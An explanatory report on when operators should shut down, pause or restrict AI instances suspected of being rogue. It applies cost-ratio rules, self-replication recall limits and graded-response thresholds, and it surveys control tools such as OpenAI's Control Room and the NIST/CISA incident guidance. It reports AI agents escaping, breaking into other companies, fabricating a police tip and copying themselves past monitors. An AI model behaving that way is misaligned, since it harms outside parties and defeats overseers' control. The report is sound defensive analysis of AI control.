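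OpenAI sends on all flagged traffic and 5% of the rest, a ratio of 20 to 1. Under the square-root rule, this ratio would be right if flagged traffic were 400 times as likely to contain misbehaviour as unflagged traffic. If the probes were as good as the running example's detector, the rule would favour a random sample of about 1% of unflagged traffic. But a larger sample helps the company find out how good its probes are.

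## Weighing missed rogues against wrongful shutdowns

In the running example, an instance that fails two independent checks is about as likely to be rogue as harmless. Whether the operator should shut it down depends on how much harm a missed rogue does compared with a wrongful shutdown.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose an instance has probability p of being rogue. If the operator leaves it running, the expected harm is p times the harm of a missed rogue. If the operator shuts it down, the expected harm is (1 − p) times the harm of a wrongful shutdown.

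The cost ratio, R, is the harm of one missed rogue divided by the harm of one wrongful shutdown. Measured in wrongful shutdowns, leaving the instance alone costs p × R and shutting it down costs 1 − p. Shutting it down is therefore better when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which gives this rule:

**shut down when p > 1 / (1 + R)**

If missing a rogue is as bad as shutting down a harmless instance, a shutdown is justified when the probability that the instance is rogue exceeds 50%. If missing a rogue is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The computer scientist Charles Elkan set out a general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which also covers cases where correct decisions do some harm.

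The table applies the rule to the running example.

| Evidence about the instance | Odds that it is rogue | Shut down if the cost ratio is above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed one check | 1 to 989,901 | about 990,000 |
| Not checked yet | 1 to 9,999 | 9,999 |
| One flag | 1 to 101 | 101 |
| Two independent flags | about 1 to 1 | about 1 |
| Three independent flags | 97 to 1 | about 0.01 |

An operator who shuts down any instance after one flag is treating a missed rogue as more than 101 times as bad as a wrongful shutdown, even if nobody at the company chose that number.

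The harm of a missed rogue is an average over all missed rogues, many of which may do no damage. If one in 100 causes $200,000 of damage and the rest cause none, the average is $2,000. If a wrongful shutdown wastes $20 of work, the cost ratio is 100, and the operator should keep running an instance that has one flag, though only by a narrow margin.

### Smoke detectors and guilty men

Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who helped found evolutionary medicine, calls the case for tolerating false alarms the smoke-detector principle. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because they want it to go off in every real fire.

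In *Good Reasons for Bad Feelings* (2019), Nesse imagines someone at a watering hole who hears a noise that could be a lion or a monkey. Running away burns 100 calories, and staying when there is a lion means losing 100,000. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,000, although at that threshold 999 out of 1,000 escapes are unnecessary. If missing a rogue likewise did 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary shutdown, an operator who couldn't check again should shut down every flagged instance in the running example, stopping 99 rogues and 9,999 harmless instances.

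Nesse's example fits cases where a false alarm does little harm. The person who runs from a monkey loses a few calories and can't safely look behind the rock first. An AI operator can usually investigate before shutting an instance down, and a wrongful shutdown may harm a customer far more than a short run harms the runner.

English law, by contrast, has traditionally preferred wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer", and Benjamin Franklin later raised the ten to a hundred. If Blackstone meant that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the same weighting would justify shutting down an AI instance only if the probability that it is rogue were at least about 91%. Two flags would be too few to reach that threshold, but three would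 be enough.

A shutdown is more like a quarantine than a conviction, though. A court punishes someone for a past act, while a defender mainly wants to prevent further harm, which a missed rogue may well cause. That is a good reason to accept a lower threshold than Blackstone's. But his maxim also restrains people with the power to punish, and that concern applies here. A company that could shut down other people's agents on weak suspicion might use this power against competitors. Preventive measures can also seriously harm innocent people, as the No Fly list did to Rahinah Ibrahim.

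### Why a ratio of errors is not a ratio of costs

Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio could refer to how bad each mistake is or how often each one happens. The psychologist Michael DeKay explained why the distinction matters in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996). The number of guilty people a court acquits for each innocent person it convicts depends on the standard of proof, how many defendants are guilty, and how well the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent.

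The same is true of AI defenders. The table shows three defenders that follow the cost-ratio rule with a cost ratio of 100 and differ only in discrimination. It uses the equal-variance model and the running example.

| Discrimination | Rogues missed | Wrongful shutdowns | Wrongful shutdowns per missed rogue |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 51 | about 1,200 | 23 |
| 4 | 20 | about 810 | 41 |
| 5 | 6 | about 310 | 55 |

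All three operators assign the same pair of weights to the two mistakes, but their error ratios range from 23 to 55, well below 100. Inferring an operator's values from its error counts would therefore give the wrong answer.

Setting a target for the error ratio causes similar trouble. To meet a regulator's target of ten missed rogues for every wrongful shutdown, a defender with a discrimination of 4 would shut down instances that are at least 56% likely to be rogue. It would miss 64 rogues and wrongly shut down about six instances. If the regulator instead required 91% certainty, the same defender would miss 81 rogues and make about one wrongful shutdown in every two screenings, or roughly 150 misses for each wrongful shutdown.

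A defender can also meet a target ratio of missed rogues to wrongful shutdowns by getting worse. If it misses five rogues for each wrongful shutdown and the target is ten, it can get there by ignoring some of the rogues it would have caught, without preventing any wrongful shutdowns.

### What a missed rogue costs

A missed rogue can steal data or break into other companies' systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, also mentions unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised control of physical equipment. OpenAI, writing about an incident it calls a "warning shot", said that without sufficient safeguards its models can find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems.

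The damage from a missed rogue often falls on people other than the operator. In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of them reached an outside party. The share is probably lower for rogue instances in general, because companies are more likely to disclose serious cases. Still, an operator that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm of a missed rogue relative to that of a wrongful shutdown.

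Harm can also build up for a long time before anyone notices. According to Parnes, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. The damage from a missed rogue depends partly on how soon the next check comes, since one caught a day later does much less damage than one that runs for months.

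### When rogues copy themselves

If rogue instances can copy themselves, the cost of a miss also depends on the defender's recall. A simple model illustrates this. Suppose that every rogue has become m live copies, including the original, by the time of the next screening, and that the defender catches each copy independently with probability r. On average, m × (1 − r) copies survive. The line of copies is certain to die out eventually if that average is below 1:

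**r > 1 − 1/m**

With five copies per round, recall has to be above 80%, and with 20 copies it has to be above 95%. At exactly 80% or 95%, the line would still die out but could take an extremely long time to do so.

With 20 copies per round and recall just above the limit, at 96%, each missed rogue leads to an average of five missed rogues in total, counting itself, before the line ends. At 99% recall, the average is 1.25. For a defender with a discrimination of 4, raising recall from 95% to 99% catches four more rogues but adds about 38,000 false alarms. That looks wasteful if rogues can't copy themselves, but may be worthwhile if they multiply twentyfold between screenings.

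When recall is below the limit, some lines of rogue copies never die out. If each rogue makes five copies per round and recall is 70%, a single missed rogue has about a 68% chance of starting a line that keeps growing.

Screening more often can achieve the same thing with fewer false alarms. If the number of copies doubles every hour, a defender that screens every four hours faces 16 copies per rogue and needs about 94% recall. With a discrimination of 4, it would raise about 6,800 false alarms per screening, or 41,000 a day. A defender that screens every hour faces only two copies per rogue and needs just over 50% recall. It would raise about 32 false alarms per screening, or 760 a day.

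These results depend on the defender's errors being independent, both between copies and between screenings, which is unlikely for copies with the same instructions and habits. Suppose the defender has 95% recall because it always recognises 95% of rogues and never recognises the other 5%. At five copies per round, one rogue of the unrecognisable kind would have 15,625 copies after six rounds, and none would set off an alarm, even though 95% recall would be more than enough if errors were independent.

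For any copy on an outside machine that the defender can't screen, its recall is zero, however well it does inside the company.

### What a wrongful shutdown costs

The most obvious harm from a wrongful shutdown is lost work. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports a warning from the security company Check Point that stopping an agent can leave a software migration, a customer's request or a report half finished. An unfinished migration can do more harm than an unfinished report, because it can leave a company with two broken systems instead of one that works.

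IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services, and that it isn't always clear whether the software's vendor or the customer should decide. The vendor may know more about how the model behaves, but the customer knows what will break if it stops.

False alarms can also make later misses more likely. Check Point warns that if security tools interrupt work too readily, users will find ways around them. Suppose customers responded to a week with many false alarms by exempting 5% of instances from monitoring. If those instances were as likely to be rogue as the rest, the defender in the running example would catch 94 of the 100 rogues instead of 99. A full estimate of the harm from a wrongful shutdown would include some of those extra misses.

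People disagree about whether a shutdown can harm the instance itself. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should prepare for it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that AI systems were conscious, and urged companies not to build systems that seem conscious.

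Even a small chance that deleting an instance harms it could affect the calculation. In the earlier example, a wrongful shutdown cost $20 and a missed rogue $2,000. If the operator thinks there is a 1% chance that deletion does the instance harm equivalent to $10,000, a wrongful shutdown costs $100 more, and the cost ratio falls from 100 to about 17. The $10,000 figure is arbitrary, and nobody knows how to choose a better one. Saving the instance's memory so that it can resume would avoid much of the problem, at least if what matters is whether the instance continues.

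### One mistake in many places

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent customers a routine update that wrongly flagged svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. On computers with a common version of Windows XP, the antivirus software quarantined the file. The computers lost their network connections and kept restarting, and hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand because the machines couldn't download a fix.

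McAfee estimated that the update affected less than 0.5% of its business customers. The software's false-positive rate per distinct file was tiny because it misjudged only one, but every affected computer had that file and needed it.

An AI defender that mistakes a common command for a sign of rogue behavior could shut down thousands of harmless instances at once. That could do much more harm than the same number of shutdowns spread over a year. A hospital that loses one of its 100 scheduling agents can give the work to the other 99, but it can't do that if all 100 stop at once. Comparing the harm of a missed rogue with the harm of a single wrongful shutdown is therefore a poor guide to a decision that affects a whole fleet.

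### When a miss could be catastrophic

Someone who thinks a rogue instance could cause a catastrophe might accept any number of wrongful shutdowns to prevent it. That implies a very high cost ratio, which pushes the rule's threshold towards zero. Above a ratio of about 990,000, the operator in the running example should shut down even the instances that have just passed a check. The operator would then stop all million instances, including any AI defenders among them, whatever the detector reports.

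For this conclusion to hold, a catastrophe must have a high probability as well as terrible consequences. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as a billion wrongful shutdowns. If one missed rogue in a million causes a catastrophe, that risk contributes 1,000 to the cost ratio. For the ratio to reach 990,000, about one missed rogue in 1,000 would have to cause a catastrophe. If the risk were that high, the operator would have to question whether to run a million instances at all.

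The argument is also wrong about the harm from stopping everything. The usual estimate of harm from a wrongful shutdown holds only if other instances, and the services they support, keep working. If an operator stops a million agents together, hospitals and banks may lose systems whose work their staff no longer know how to do by hand. People could die from a mass shutdown as well as from a missed rogue, so the possibility of catastrophe doesn't by itself show which mistake is worse.

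If a missed rogue would do much more harm than a wrongful shutdown, a temporary stop to one kind of work can still be worthwhile. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its monitors caught an escape in September 2026. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. The pause gave OpenAI time to make future misses less dangerous, which moving a detector's threshold alone can't do.

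### Testing before treating

So far the operator has had only two options, but doctors who suspect an illness can also order a test. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when to order one in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). Their method uses two thresholds for the probability of illness. Below the lower one, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. Between them, the doctor orders the test and treats only if the result is positive.

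For a defender, let r and f be the recall and false-positive rate of the next check, and c its cost as a share of the harm of a wrongful shutdown. The thresholds are:

**lower threshold = (f + c) / (f + r × R)**

**upper threshold = (1 − f − c) / (1 − f + (1 − r) × R)**

Suppose missing a rogue is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful shutdown, and running the next check is a thousandth as bad. The check has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The operator should then run it when the probability that an instance is rogue is between about 1 in 90,000 and 9%, leave the instance running below that range, and shut it down above it. In the running example, this means checking every instance, rechecking any that is flagged once, and shutting down any that is flagged twice.

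Without the second check, the same operator should have shut instances down after one flag, because 1,000 is greater than 101. With the check available, shutting down after one flag makes sense only if a missed rogue is more than about 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful shutdown. This assumes that a rogue does no extra damage during the second check and that the two checks have independent errors.

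### Watch, restrict, pause or delete

An operator can also choose how severely to intervene. It can watch an instance more closely, restrict its access, pause it or delete it. Milder responses generally do less harm to a harmless instance but leave a rogue more freedom. The table shows how each response can have its own threshold, using invented numbers and treating a missed rogue as 100 times as bad as a wrongful shutdown.

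| Response | Harm if the instance is harmless (deletion = 1) | Share of a rogue's damage prevented | Use when the probability is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Watch more closely | 0.005 | 20% | 0.025% |
| Restrict access | 0.05 | 70% | 0.09% |
| Pause | 0.2 | 95% | 0.6% |
| Delete | 1 | 99% | 17% |

Above each threshold, a response prevents enough extra damage to outweigh the extra harm it does, compared with the response in the row before. For example, pausing a harmless instance does more harm than restricting it, by 0.15 of a wrongful deletion. If the instance is rogue, pausing it prevents another 25% of its damage, which is as bad as 25 wrongful deletions. The operator should therefore pause an instance rather than restrict it when the odds that it is rogue are above 0.15 / 25, or 0.006.

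With these numbers, the operator would leave an unchecked instance alone, pause it after one flag and delete it after two independent flags. If the only choices were deleting an instance or doing nothing, the operator would let it keep running after one flag, because 100 is slightly below 101. Pausing is reversible and does little harm, so the operator can do it on evidence too weak to justify deletion.

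OpenAI built this kind of response for the long-running model whose access it paused in 2026. A monitor follows the model's whole course of action and can pause the session and alert the user. If the user decides the alarm was false, the model continues. This works well when the user is at the keyboard, but someone who left an agent running overnight may lose eight hours to a false alarm. It also relies on the user recognising a rogue, which even expert auditors found difficult in research transcripts.

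Check Point favours an even milder option that it calls agentic steering. The software compares each planned action with the agent's original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers a safe alternative. In the company's own experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did without security controls. Check Point sells security software, and these were research trials rather than tests of a finished product.

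Check Point would reserve immediate, automatic shutdown for agents that an attacker has hijacked, and prefers steering for those that are merely too determined to finish their task. ETN cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of the second kind. In that attack, agents that were only trying to complete an evaluation broke into another company, which suggests that the choice between shutdown and steering shouldn't depend on the agent's motive.

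### When another safeguard is worth having

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered how many safeguards a decision needs. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him an oral hearing. The court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard. It decided that a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because the evidence came mainly from medical records and because Eldridge could get full back pay if he won.

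In the running example, a second independent check spares about 9,900 harmless instances and wrongly clears one rogue. A third spares about 99 more and wrongly clears another rogue. Even ignoring the expense of running the checks, the second is worth having only if missing a rogue is less than about 10,000 times as bad as shutting down a harmless instance, and the third only if it is less than about 101 times as bad. An operator who fears missing rogues might therefore want two checks before deleting an instance, but not three.

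The court's reasoning also supports pausing an instance first and reviewing it afterwards, since a pause is easier to undo than a deletion. But undoing a decision doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime. Justice William Brennan wrote in his dissent that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost their home to foreclosure and had to sleep in one bed. Similarly, pausing an agent for an hour just before it renews a website's security certificate may take the site offline.

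### How operators stop agents in practice

OpenAI's Control Room can stop a research job when a person or another AI system orders it to. Each job gets an identification number, which it must present whenever it requests output from a model. If Control Room has cancelled the job, the model produces no more output for it. The Insider reports that a monitoring model oversees the training of every frontier model and can order Control Room to stop a job on the basis of its own flag.

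Control Room is less drastic than deletion. According to CIOL, the underlying research program can keep running but can't get any more output from the model. But the order applies to every model that uses the same job number, so one false alarm could stop many harmless agents at once.

Control Room is "fail-closed", meaning that when it fails, it denies all requests for model output until it recovers. During the outage, OpenAI treats every job as too risky to run, as if missing a rogue were far worse than a wrongful shutdown. This is easier to justify for research than for a public service, because most of the harm from a delayed experiment falls on the company itself. Raj reports that Control Room covers research, while the infrastructure that serves outside customers has its own systems for taking models down.

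The guide that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition excludes agents that follow an attacker's planted instructions, because the agencies regard those actions as instructed, but this report counts such agents as rogue.

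The guide recommends deciding in advance how to respond to particular situations and building systems that enforce those decisions automatically. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the recommended response as automatically shutting down the affected activity and pausing similar agents. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that whether to pause similar agents depends on how serious the incident is.

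That is a graded response, with the more severe action for the most strongly suspected agent. But pausing similar agents could turn one false alarm into thousands of wrongful pauses, so it makes more sense after a confirmed incident than after a single flag. The guide recommends that organisations set criteria and severity scores for incidents, but none of its ten practices, as National Law Review summarises them, includes counting wrongful shutdowns.

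The agencies also want shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Tampering is a strong sign of a rogue, so stopping the agent is reasonable. An outage is weak evidence that any particular agent is rogue, but it removes the means of catching one. How long an operator can safely tolerate an outage depends on how quickly a missed rogue could do damage.

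In May 2026, CISA (2026) and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations adopting AI agents to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted by TinyFish. Reversibility reduces the harm from both missed rogues and false alarms, because operators can undo a rogue agent's actions or restore an agent they stopped by mistake.

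Few companies seem to stop agents automatically. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports on a January Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Only 11% had automatic blocking for agents that exceed their task, while 38% leave the decision to a person and 24% just record what happened.

TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that an authorised administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's kill switch, whereas a product from Trust3 AI can stop an agent automatically when its security score falls below a preset threshold. By choosing the threshold, the buyer decides how much weight to give a missed rogue relative to a wrongful shutdown. To choose it sensibly, the buyer would need to know how likely an agent with a given score is to be rogue.

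The companies in the survey may be right to be cautious about automatic shutdown. If only 1% of their alarms are true and a typical stray agent does little damage, waiting for a person to review each alarm prevents many wrongful shutdowns. Waiting would be dangerous with agents that can break into other systems within minutes. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from participants in a NIST workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. An automatic pause followed by human review would suit those cases better, if somebody is available to release the harmless agents.
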